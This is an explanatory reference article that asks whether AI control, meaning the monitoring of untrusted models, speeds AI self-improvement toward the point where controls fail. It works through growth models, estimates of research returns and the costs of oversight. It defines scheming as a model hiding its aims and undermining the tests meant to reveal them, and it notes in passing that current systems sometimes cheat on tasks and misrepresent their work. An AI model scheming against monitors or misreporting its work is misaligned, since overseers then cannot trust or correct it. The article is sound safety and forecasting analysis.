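# How making untrusted AI models usable for AI research affects the speed of AI self-improvement

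## What the claim says and the terms it uses

AI companies increasingly use their own models to do the research that produces the next models. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them, which was not true a year earlier. AI control is a branch of safety research that looks for ways to get useful work from a model that might be working against its developers. If control lets companies use models they do not trust for AI research, AI may improve itself faster, and the companies may sooner reach the point where their controls no longer work.

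The claim is that safeguards speed up the whole process of AI improvement by making untrusted models usable for research. Suppose a company has just trained a model that could do most of its research. The model writes the code for an experiment, runs it, reads the results and proposes what to try next, and it costs far less than a human researcher. But the safety team cannot show that it has no hidden aims. The company could shelve the model and continue with its staff and older models, use it without safeguards, or use it while people and weaker models check what it does. How strong the claim looks depends largely on what the company would have done if the third option weren't available.

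### Trust, monitors and control

An untrusted model is one that is capable enough to be dangerous if it had hidden aims, and that nobody has shown to lack them. A well-behaved model can therefore still be untrusted. A trusted model is one that its developers judge unable or unlikely to subvert them, and therefore fit to monitor other models. Trusted models are usually weaker because it is hard to rule out scheming, in which a model conceals its aims and undermines the tests meant to reveal them. Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* says that, without a scientific breakthrough, the group knows only one way to rule out scheming with confidence, which is to find that a model is too weak to do it. The ability that makes a model good at research therefore also removes the grounds for trusting it.

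A monitor is a model or person that checks an untrusted model's work and actions. AI control is the set of measures, including monitors, meant to keep a model from causing serious harm even if it is trying to. Alignment instead aims to produce models that don't try to cause such harm. Redwood Research compares control to how a careful company handles its staff. The company assumes that some employees may be compromised and limits the damage they could do.

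The usable share is the fraction of potential AI research labour that remains after subtracting what is lost to restrictions on use and to oversight. A shelved model has a usable share of 0%, and a model that works without any restriction or oversight has a share of 100%. Chan and colleagues estimate the potential labour by dividing the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) that a company's chips can generate in a day by the number a model generates in doing a researcher's day of work. OpenAI alone can generate on the order of 10 trillion tokens a day, and a researcher-day takes roughly 500,000, which gives the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by a factor of ten either way. They assume that expert-level models will cost no more to run than today's. They do not calculate the effect of a 1% usable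 share, but on their central estimate it would still leave the equivalent of 200,000 researchers, against the thousands that leading companies employ. A 1% share could still be much less useful than 100%, and 200,000 AI researchers would not work anything like 200,000 times as fast as one, because researchers duplicate each other's efforts and need the same chips for their experiments.

Proponents of control offer it as a way to make AI safe only up to some level of capability. Redwood Research aims at early "transformatively useful" AI, meaning systems that could substantially reduce the risk from later systems, probably by speeding up research and some other tasks by a large factor, perhaps thirty. It expects such systems to be very dangerous without safeguards but still controllable with them. Beyond some level of capability, systems stop being controllable because the trusted overseers,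 both people and weaker models, have limited abilities. When the gap between overseers and model grows too wide, no practical set of safeguards works, and eventually developers cannot even tell whether theirs does. The control limit is the capability level beyond which developers can no longer rely on the available oversight to contain an untrusted model.

Critics and defenders agree on this scope. In *The Case Against AI Control Research*, John Wentworth argues against giving control much research effort and describes it as concerned only with early systems and not meant to generalise to stronger ones. A proponent in the comments accepted this as a fair account of control's main limitations but rejected the conclusion. The length of the useful period matters more here. Redwood Research thinks that if companies develop capabilities as fast as they can, the time from controllable, transformatively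 useful AI to the first uncontrollable AI could well be too short, for example six months or a year. It offers these figures as a judgement and gives no model to support them. It hopes companies will hold off from building uncontrollable systems for several years. The plan therefore depends on companies moving slowly through the stage in which controlled models would be doing much of the research.

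### Why software allows a fast loop

In the software feedback loop, better AI does more AI research, which further improves AI software, while the stock of computing hardware stays the same. Chan and colleagues count data, algorithms, training methods and the management of research as software, along with code. For example, suppose a company's chips can run a million AI researchers, and one of them finds a way to do the same work with half the computation. Once the company installs the change, the same chips can run two million, all of which can look for the next saving. A gain in capability makes each AI researcher better instead of adding more of them, but the company can put it back into research just as quickly once the new model is ready.

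Chip-making has a feedback loop too, since engineers use computers to design better chips. But a better design can speed up further design work only after a factory has made the chips and someone has installed them in a data centre, which usually takes years. People also do much of this work. Chan and colleagues think AI research may differ because, as AI systems replace people on more of the tasks, each software advance speeds up a larger part of the process that produced it. They calculate that with full automation, even the present pace of efficiency gains would multiply the automated workforce a hundredfold over months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. The estimated time range is wide, and the data behind it also vary widely. The price of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen by 9-fold to 900-fold a year,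 depending on the level, and cheaper hardware accounts for part of the fall.

The generation time is how long one trip round the loop takes, from an AI system to its improved successor. Large training runs, which can now last three months or more, limit how short it can be unless developers find ways round them. Growth models describe the loop with two quantities. The software level, A, is how much AI capability or AI labour a fixed stock of hardware yields. The returns to research, r, compare the gain from extra research labour with the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Under full automation, progress accelerates if r exceeds 1. Self-sustaining acceleration is AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in human researchers or computing hardware. The interval is the calendar time from roughly human-level AI researchers to clearly superhuman systems.

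### From Good's machine to the present debate

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the classic version of the loop in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He was in favour of it, and opened the paper by asserting that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He added the proviso that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. AI control deals with cases where a machine doesn't meet that proviso, or where nobody can check whether it does.

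Eliezer Yudkowsky later recast the argument as a question about returns on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much additional intelligence a system gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. Recent writers address the same question but start earlier than Good did, with ordinary companies automating a growing share of their own work long before any machine outdoes people at everything. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on the subject with participants from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that the participants disagreed about whether AI progress was more likely to accelerate or to level off, but broadly agreed that an explosion was possible and warranted preparation.

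In a September 2026 paper, Chan and co-authors, including some from OpenAI and Anthropic, go further and conclude that preliminary evidence suggests a software-driven explosion is possible. They also call that evidence mixed and partly indirect.

Little of this work examines how control affects the speed of AI self-improvement. *The Control Paradox*, a 2026 forum post, links the two directly. It argues that a company would do better to release a dangerous, misaligned model to the public than to keep it under tight control internally, where it would drive the company's research and set off an intelligence explosion. The post assumes this speed-up without arguing for it. Its case for release rests mostly on the hope that early, smaller disasters would alert the public.

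### The claim in five steps

Spelled out, the claim runs as follows.

1. Control makes more AI labour usable for AI research.
2. The extra labour speeds up software progress.
3. Faster software progress shortens the interval.
4. The control limit arrives sooner.
5. Less time remains to use the safety research that the controlled models have produced.

Whether control adds any labour depends on what the company would do without it. If the company would otherwise shelve its model, control makes some of the model's labour usable. If it would have used the model anyway, control can only reduce the labour available, because monitoring takes computing power, review takes time and restrictions rule out some tasks. Toner and colleagues expect competition to push developers to automate as rapidly as they can, even where they dislike the effects. To the extent that they are right, control slows AI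 research and the claim fails at its first step. Regulation could change this. Chan and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider making adequate safety measures, such as robust monitoring, a condition of continued development or deployment. Under such a rule, good safeguards would allow companies to use labour that would otherwise be off limits.

More labour does not speed up research if something else is scarce. Experiments need computing power, training needs data, and some tasks may be hard to automate. If a company gives an untrusted model only work that its monitors can easily check, it might leave the hard-to-check work, such as choosing research directions, to people, whose speed would then limit the research. In that case, even a high usable share would speed up research only a little.

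Software progress could also speed up without shortening the interval. If most of the gain comes before AI researchers reach human level, the interval begins earlier but may last just as long. If ideas get harder to find faster than the AI workforce grows, the acceleration fades. Training time can also set a minimum length for the interval. Suppose, for illustration, that superhuman systems are four generations away and each generation needs a three-month training run. The interval then lasts at least a year, however many AI researchers the company has. Developers might avoid this minimum by repeatedly improving one model after its initial training. Chan and colleagues find no direct evidence on how much slow processes such as training runs would hold progress back.

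Faster progress makes models cross the control limit, which is a level of capability, sooner only if that level stays the same and the company keeps developing more capable models. Better monitors could raise the limit, as could a method for showing that a strong model has no hidden aims, since that model could then serve as a trusted monitor. A company could also stop before reaching the limit, as Redwood Research hopes. The limit could also fall. Participants in the Georgetown workshop expected automated research to produce fewer outputs that people can read, with less time to review them, and Chan and colleagues add that people who no longer do the research may lose the expertise to spot problems in it. If the limit fell for these reasons, models would cross it sooner than the faster progress alone implies.

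If the interval shrank from two years to one but safety researchers got twice as much done each month, they would still finish the same amount of work. Alan Chan and four co-authors, in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), expect automation to help both safety and capability research, but think safety may be harder to accelerate because it is harder to measure. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* makes the stronger claim that automation will probably speed up capability research much more than alignment research. Even if both sped up equally, somebody would still have to check each safety result, decide to rely on it and build it into the next system, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* warns that human and institutional responses may not accelerate along with AI. Supporters and critics of control disagree about whether the research gained is worth the time lost.

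All five steps are matters of degree, so the claim could be true and the effect still small.

### Which evidence bears on which step

Company records are the most direct evidence on usable labour. They can show which models a company restricted, what it later allowed and how much work its staff then handed over. Outsiders see little of this because, as Toner and colleagues point out, information on automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. Experiments can test whether extra AI labour speeds up progress if they hold hardware fixed and vary the amount or quality of that labour.

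Growth models estimate the length of the interval, but their results depend heavily on the estimated returns to research. Companies could improve those estimates by disclosing how they divide spending among staff, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI researchers. Better data may not end the disagreement. Toner and colleagues found that people who expect different futures also start from different assumptions about how AI research works, and can interpret the same new evidence differently.

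Tests in which weaker monitors check stronger models provide evidence about the control limit, especially when they widen the gap between the two. These tests can show a trend more easily than a threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is difficult to assess at what point models become likely enough to undermine control to justify mandatory safeguards. There is least to measure on the question of how much time is left to use safety research. It would help to compare how fast automated safety research and automated capability research advance, and to record how long companies take to adopt a safety result. For now, both sides rely largely on argument.

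## Growth models of AI research that feeds on itself

Software progress keeps accelerating only if extra AI labour speeds it up by more than the growing difficulty of the research slows it down. Charles Jones published an equation for this trade-off in 1995 as a model of how research drives economic growth, and most attempts to estimate how fast AI could improve itself use some version of it.

### The basic equation

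The equation gives the speed of software progress at a given moment:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left-hand side is the rate at which the software level, A, is rising. E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ determines how much adding labour speeds up progress. Doubling the labour doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but raises it only about 1.4 times if λ is 0.5, because researchers duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. The exponent β determines how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, a team of fixed size adds the same amount to A every year, which is a shrinking percentage as A grows. If β is larger, the yearly amount also shrinks as A grows.

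As long as people do the research, E, the effective number of researchers, grows only as fast as companies can hire. Full automation makes E depend on A, because better software yields more AI labour from the same chips. Chan and colleagues set E equal to kA, where k is a constant that would be lower if less than 100% of the AI labour were usable. This formula fits most easily when software progress makes models cheaper to run. It fits less easily when progress makes them more capable, because E must then rise in proportion to the gain in capability. Chan and colleagues themselves call that assumption potentially questionable.

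Substituting kA for E gives dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β), where c = k^λ. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate of software, c × A^(λ−β). This rate rises as software improves only if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is greater than 1. If r equals 1, software grows at a constant percentage rate. If r is below 1, the percentage rate falls even though the AI workforce keeps growing.

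A toy example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates the condition. Suppose a company's chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough new ideas to double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months to write them. If the doubling after that takes 18 papers, the four researchers need four and a half months, so progress is slowing down.

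If each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings would take 2 months, then 1.5 months, then a little over a month, and the whole infinite series would be over after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but the workforce doubles each time, so progress accelerates whenever each doubling needs less than twice as many papers as the last.

Infinite progress in eight months is impossible. Chan and colleagues point out that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches computational and physical limits. Nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

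### What past research suggests about r

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the human research effort behind it has grown. If r is 1.5, each doubling of cumulative research effort has brought 1.5 doublings of the software level.

Most published estimates come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Epoch also published a 2025 analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill that Chan and colleagues rely on. The table gives the figures that Forethought and Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, report from this work. The ranges are 90% intervals, except for chess, where Tadepalli calculated a 95% interval from the published standard error.

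| Field | Central estimate of r | Range | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Computer vision (earlier estimate) | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 | Epoch AI |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | Epoch AI |
| Data efficiency in reinforcement learning | 1.6 | – | Epoch AI |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | – | Epoch AI |
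| Linear programming | 1.1 | – | Epoch AI |

Ho and Whitfill also studied a third subfield, with an interval from 0.38 to 2.71. Their central estimates for all three subfields lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Language models are the most relevant subfield and the only one whose interval is entirely above 1. Taken at face value, these results favour acceleration. But the data have several problems, and some of them mean the true value could easily be below 1.

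The most serious problem is that AI companies were using rapidly growing amounts of computing power throughout the period. Some software improvements help mainly in large training runs, including the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. An estimate based on this period may therefore credit software with gains that also needed more hardware. Tadepalli cites an experiment in which Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older designs with and without particular innovations and extrapolated the results to large training runs. The innovations accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which only about 2.6-fold did not depend on scale. If new ideas also need ever larger training runs to produce gains, r would be much lower with hardware held fixed than the historical figures suggest.

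The estimates may also be too low. Most of them ignore improvements that developers make after a model's main training, such as giving it better tools. They also treat a gain in capability as worth only a proportional increase in the number of researchers. If no number of mediocre researchers can replace an excellent one, better models could add much more to research than the estimates assume.

Ho and Whitfill measure research effort by counting the people who publish papers in a field, which leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose ideas those researchers borrow. If the number of researchers in the neighbouring fields grew faster or slower than in the field itself, the estimate of r will be too high or too low. The estimates of r for AI research also measure how efficiently developers can train a model, whereas the size of an AI workforce depends most directly on how cheaply a company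 can run one.

Even a perfect estimate would be based on a period when research effort grew fairly slowly. Chan and colleagues note that researchers have tested these equations against growth of a few percent a year, but an automated research workforce could grow at double-digit rates or much faster. So the historical record makes r above 1 plausible, but it is too limited to settle the question.

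### From r to a number of months

Chan and colleagues use the estimates to calculate a timetable for software progress. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's central values across the three subfields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. The growth rate of software is then proportional to A^0.39, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before.

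The calculation assumes that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements now take to double training efficiency. Each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, so growth becomes ten times faster after about 8.5 doublings. Rounding up to nine doublings gives a total of about 17 months. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

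The calculation leaves out shortages of computing power and data. It also treats improvement as continuous, even though by the third doubling, software is doubling in about 2.6 months, less time than some large training runs take. If the series continues past the nine doublings, infinitely many more fit into the following two months, so the equation is clearly no guide to what happens that far out.

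The value of λ is also odd. At 1.40, twice as many researchers would make progress about 2.6 times as fast, although Chan and colleagues list duplicated effort among the reasons to expect less than that. Tadepalli's version of the equation doesn't allow λ above 1. Whether progress accelerates depends only on the ratio of λ to β, but the timetable depends on the difference between them. If r stays at 1.39 and the first doubling still takes 4.5 months, the tenfold pace arrives after about 23 months with λ at 1 and about 44 months with λ at 0.5. These two figures are illustrative calculations and appear in neither paper.

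The starting speed matters at least as much. Chan and colleagues assume that progress starts at today's pace, with no immediate speedup from full automation. Forethought expects the arrival of millions of AI researchers to speed up progress immediately. It thinks software efficiency now doubles about every six months, and its rough estimate is that this might then drop to every month or two. If the first doubling took one month, the 17 months would shrink to less than four.

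### Whether the loop already sustains itself

The condition r > 1 applies to the case where AI does all the research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether the loop is strong enough now, while people still do part of the work.

They describe each link in the loop by its elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Because each link passes on the change from the one before, the strength of the whole loop is the product of the elasticities. For example, if a 1% gain in algorithms raised capability by 2%, and each 1% of capability raised research effort by 0.3%, the product of those two links would be 0.6. Progress accelerates without more people or hardware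 if the following product exceeds 1:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithms

The return to research corresponds to r. Cunningham and colleagues calculate it by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year, which gives a return of 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They estimate the response of capability to algorithms at about 6.5, based on how scores have risen with training compute and assuming that better algorithms raise scores just as more compute would.

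They have almost no direct evidence of how strongly research effort responds to capability, the remaining quantity, but they can calculate how strong the response must be. One divided by 6.5 is about 0.15, so each additional point on the index must raise research productivity by at least 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so the condition would hold at Anthropic if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

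To see how far current systems are from this, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI made engineers any faster. The two models are 16 points apart. Anthropic staff surveyed in 2026 reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which works out to about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. A twofold gain would mean about 4% per point. Research output also rises by less than engineers' productivity, because research needs more than their labour.

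This is decent evidence that the loop was not self-sustaining on average over that period, but the threshold is less certain than it looks. It depends on a return to research of exactly 1, which comes from two rough growth rates that happen to match. With Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 1.89 for language models, the threshold would fall to about 8%, just under the 9% estimate. The two returns aren't fully comparable, because Ho and Whitfill count only researchers as research effort, while Cunningham and colleagues also count computing power. Still, a small change in the data could reverse the result.

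The 9% also averages over a period when the effect was probably growing. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Chan and colleagues, who cite their work, think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

A loop that passes the threshold could still stall after a temporary spurt. Suppose the cost of training has two parts and AI can reduce only one. Once that part is almost free, the other makes up nearly the whole cost, and reducing the first part further barely matters. Some parts also have little room to improve. Software that already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are cheap to check, such as making models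 cheaper to run, and less with new model designs, which are expensive to test.

Models might also become extremely good at improving algorithms without improving as much at other things. Cunningham and colleagues think such a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. The length of the interval would then depend on which abilities count. A company's models might far outperform people at optimising code but still lack the judgement to choose a research direction.

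### Two conditions in place of one

Tadepalli objects that the basic equation adds up labour as if research effort were a single quantity. This implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and the same problem arises with many copies of a weak AI model.

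He instead divides research into tasks, all of which have to be done. AI progress helps by raising what he calls capability, which is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, which is how much work a unit of computing power produces on those tasks. More of one can't make up for a lack of the other.

If efficiency improves but capability doesn't, the company has an almost unlimited supply of AI labour for some tasks and has to wait for people to do the rest. With Tadepalli's baseline assumptions, his formula implies that if AI can do half of the tasks, unlimited AI labour raises total research output at most about sixfold. In this model, the limit is the same whether people keep a task because AI can't do it or because the company won't let AI do it. If capability improves but efficiency doesn't, the company has to spread the same AI labour over more tasks, and total output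 soon stops growing.

Each side has its own version of r, and progress accelerates indefinitely only if both are above 1. Tadepalli pools four estimates of how fast the computation needed for a given result has fallen, which together imply that efficiency improved about 2.5-fold a year. The number of staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of these growth rates on a logarithmic scale gives an r of 1.07 for efficiency, barely above the threshold.

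Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. Since 2023 the longest horizon has doubled about every 131 days, and he attributes 46% of the growth to software. He then estimates how research work is spread across tasks of different lengths, and calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. This gives a return of 3.45, well above the threshold.

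That number is based on very little data. The estimate of how much work is in long tasks uses only 15 tasks, which took people between 4 and 18.5 hours. If he had started from tasks longer than one hour, the return would be about 1.4, with everything else the same. The model also assumes that the pattern in these short tasks continues up to real research projects, which can last for months.

To combine the uncertainties, Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of values from ranges meant to span the published evidence. The 95% interval is 0.45 to 2.52 for the efficiency return and 0.60 to 8.22 for the capability return. Capability and efficiency both grew fast enough in 49% of the draws, only capability did in 37%, only efficiency did in 7%, and neither did in 7%. He warns that the 49% isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the data are too noisy and too old to support such an estimate.

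A more robust result is that efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the draws. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning everything else combined. The four estimates he pools differ widely. Using only the highest would give an efficiency return of about 1.4, while the lowest, which counts only gains that don't depend on scale, would give about 0.1.

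His model omits AI systems with better research judgement than any person, except as a gain in efficiency. It also never reaches full automation, because people always keep some of the tasks. Both omissions make it less useful for the later part of the interval. The model also leaves out the computing power researchers need for experiments, which may be the biggest obstacle.

### Whether computing power holds research back

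AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. If a company suddenly gained a million AI researchers but no more chips, most of the researchers might end up waiting to run their tests.

How bad this would be depends on how well labour can replace experiments. More researchers could think harder about which experiments to run, design smaller ones, or get more out of the results. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. If it is zero, labour and computing power are useful only in fixed proportions, like drivers and buses, and extra labour alone achieves nothing. If it is above 1, a large enough increase in labour can make up for a fixed supply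 of computing power.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power at AI companies. Tadepalli reports two estimates from the paper, with opposite implications. When the input is all research computing power, the estimate is 2.58, which would allow the software loop to accelerate. When the input is experiments at the scale of the largest models, it is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the loop would stall.

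Even an elasticity between these extremes could prevent acceleration. Suppose the elasticity is 1 and computing power accounts for two thirds of research spending, a share Tadepalli takes from Ho and Whitfill. Labour then contributes only a third of the total effect, so r has to be divided by three. Central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 become 0.4 to 0.6, well below the threshold.

Much therefore depends on whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest training runs. Chan and colleagues think the evidence is mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in a much larger model. But researchers already extrapolate from very small training runs to large ones, and more research could improve those extrapolations. AI researchers might also concentrate on ideas that need less testing.

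Forethought also replies that better algorithms have historically reduced the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them. This helps if experiments can stay the same size, but not by itself if they have to keep pace with the largest models. The same improvements let a company train an effectively larger model, and the experiments needed to improve that model grow too. Chan and colleagues make this point about Whitfill and Wu's analysis.

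In practice the stock of chips wouldn't stay fixed either. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, and more capable models bring in revenue that pays for more chips. This growth would loosen the constraint, though much more slowly than software can change.

Companies could help settle the question by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this but concede that it would be expensive. More cheaply, companies could ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

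### How long the interval might last

The length of the interval depends on r, on how fast software is improving when AI researchers reach human level, and on how much further it must improve to produce clearly superhuman systems.

The interval could be short even if r is below 1. Forethought considers a case in which r is 0.7 and software takes one month to double when full automation arrives. Each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, which rules out runaway growth, but software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. If r were 3, each doubling would take 63% as long as the last, so the fifth would take about five days. If that pattern continued without limit, all the doublings would be complete in less than three months, so the two cases would differ greatly within the first year.

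The distance to superhuman systems is much harder to estimate. A rough estimate combines two of the results above. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index on Cunningham and colleagues' figures, so the nine doublings in Chan and colleagues' 17 months would add about 40. That is two and a half times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. This assumes that the past relationship between efficiency and scores continues, and nobody knows which score would count as clearly superhuman.

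For *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden ran a simulation that drew three quantities at random from wide ranges: the initial speed-up from full automation, the value of r (from 0.4 to 3.6), and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. They put the chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into less than one year at about 60%, and of fitting in more than ten years at about 20%. A year of progress here means a year at recent rates, including the contribution of better and more plentiful hardware. Getting from human-level AI researchers to superhuman systems would therefore probably take less than a year if it requires three such years of progress, but longer if it requires ten. The ranges are largely Davidson and Houlden's judgement, and so are the resulting probabilities.

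In the takeoff forecast published with its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a median of about one year, with wide margins of error, between the first AI that can do all the coding of a company's best engineers and superintelligence. Its forecasters estimated how long each stage would take if people did all the research, then divided by the speed-up they expected from AI at that stage. The year starts before AI matches people at the rest of research, so the time from that point to superintelligence would be somewhat shorter. The result depends heavily on the assumed speed-ups, which rise from fivefold to around two thousandfold. Much of that increase comes from AI with better research judgement than the best people, which Tadepalli's model leaves out.

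Other forecasters expected slower growth. In a pilot study that METR published in August 2025, participants estimated the chance that the growth rate of effective compute, which combines hardware and software progress, would triple by 2029. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters, people with exceptional records of past predictions. Even tripled growth would be far slower than growth in the later stages of the AI Futures Project's forecast.

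## How much oversight changes the speed in these models

None of the growth models described so far includes AI control. Adding it requires assumptions about how much AI labour oversight uses and what the company would have done without control. The calculations below add control to the equations from Chan and colleagues and from Tadepalli. They are original to this reference and have all the weaknesses of those equations.

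### What a fixed oversight cost does

In Chan and colleagues' equation, research labour under full automation equals kA, where k is a constant and A is the software level. If the company can use only a share u of that labour, research labour becomes ukA, and progress at any given software level runs at u^λ times its unrestricted speed.

Suppose monitoring and restrictions take up a fifth of the AI labour, so u is 0.8. With λ at 1.40, progress runs at about 73% of full speed, and each doubling of software takes about 1.37 times as long. The nine doublings that would take 17 months without restrictions take about 23 months. If oversight takes up half of the labour, progress runs at 38% of full speed and the nine doublings take about 45 months.

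These delays are probably overestimates, because 1.40 is a suspiciously high value for λ. With λ at 1, the doublings take 1.25 times as long when u is 0.8 and twice as long when u is 0.5. With λ at 0.5, they take about 1.1 and 1.4 times as long. A lower λ means that AI researchers duplicate more of each other's work, so a company loses less by taking some of them away.

Oversight that takes up a fixed share of AI labour doesn't change r, the returns to research. If it takes half, the remaining half still doubles whenever the total doubles, so a loop that would accelerate with all of the AI labour also accelerates with half of it, but takes longer to reach any given level.

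### What the company would do otherwise

Without control, a company might run the untrusted model with no safeguards, use only weaker models that it trusts, or leave the research to its staff. The table shows how long nine doublings of software take in each case, with λ at 1.40 and r at 1.39. The middle column starts from the 4.5-month doubling time that Chan and colleagues assume. The right-hand column is based on the assumption that full automation immediately cuts the doubling time to one month, the faster end of Forethought's rough estimate.

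| How the company does its research | Starting from 4.5 months | Starting from one month |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted model, no safeguards | 17 months | 4 months |
| Untrusted model under control, 80% usable | 23 months | 5 months |
| Untrusted model under control, 50% usable | 45 months | 10 months |
| Trusted models one doubling behind | 45 months | 10 months |
| Staff alone, at today's pace | 40 months | 40 months |

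Compared with unrestricted use, control can only add time in this equation. With 80% of the labour usable, it adds about six months to the 17 months needed without it. In practice the gap could be smaller, because unmonitored labour may be less useful than it seems. Chan and colleagues note that today's systems sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. If nobody catches a false result, other AI researchers may build on it and waste far more work than went into producing it. Monitoring that catches such results early could make up for some of the time it adds. If unrestricted use led to an incident that stopped research for more than six months, the company would have been faster with control.

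Whether using an untrusted model under control is faster than using a trusted model depends on how far behind the trusted model is. A trusted model one doubling behind supplies half as much AI labour from the same chips, so control is faster if it leaves more than half of the untrusted model's labour usable. This threshold falls to a quarter if the trusted model is two doublings behind, and to an eighth if it is three behind.

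That gap would probably widen as progress speeds up. Suppose it always takes 4.5 months to establish that a model is safe. At the start of the 17-month timetable, a 4.5-month-old model is one doubling behind the newest. By the end, when software doubles about every two weeks, it is nearly five doublings behind and supplies only about 4% as much labour. So even if oversight greatly reduced the useful work a company got from its newest models, the company would eventually gain more by using them under oversight than by waiting until it could trust them.

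The figures for staff alone assume that the company keeps hiring fast enough to hold today's pace. In the middle column, staff alone are slightly faster than an untrusted model used at 50%, which can't be right for a company that keeps its staff and adds many AI researchers. This result comes from assuming that a full AI workforce starts out no faster than today's research, so half of that workforce starts out slower. The right-hand column is more useful, and suggests that control could make research several times as fast as it would be with the model shelved, even with half of the labour lost.

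The size of that gain depends mostly on the initial jump from automation, for which there is little evidence. A company that shelves one model can also keep using older ones, which would put it closer to the position of the company with trusted models. These equations can't be used to predict which option companies would choose, so that has to be learned from the companies' records.

### When oversight gets more expensive as AI labour grows

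Assuming that oversight reduces usable AI labour by a fixed percentage is optimistic if people have to check the work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts can't understand. Suppose a company has 1,000 reviewers and each can check the work of ten AI researchers. The company can then use at most 10,000 AI researchers, even if its chips could run 20 million. The usable share would be 0.05%, and it would halve each time better software doubled the number the chips could run. Usable labour would stop growing, so there would be almost no feedback loop.

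Reviewers may also get worse at reviewing. The same paper cites research in which using AI impaired people's conceptual understanding, code reading and debugging. Automation frees up staff time that a company could use for review, but *Measuring AI R&D Automation* warns that the company could instead use that time to advance capabilities, which would increase the oversight needed.

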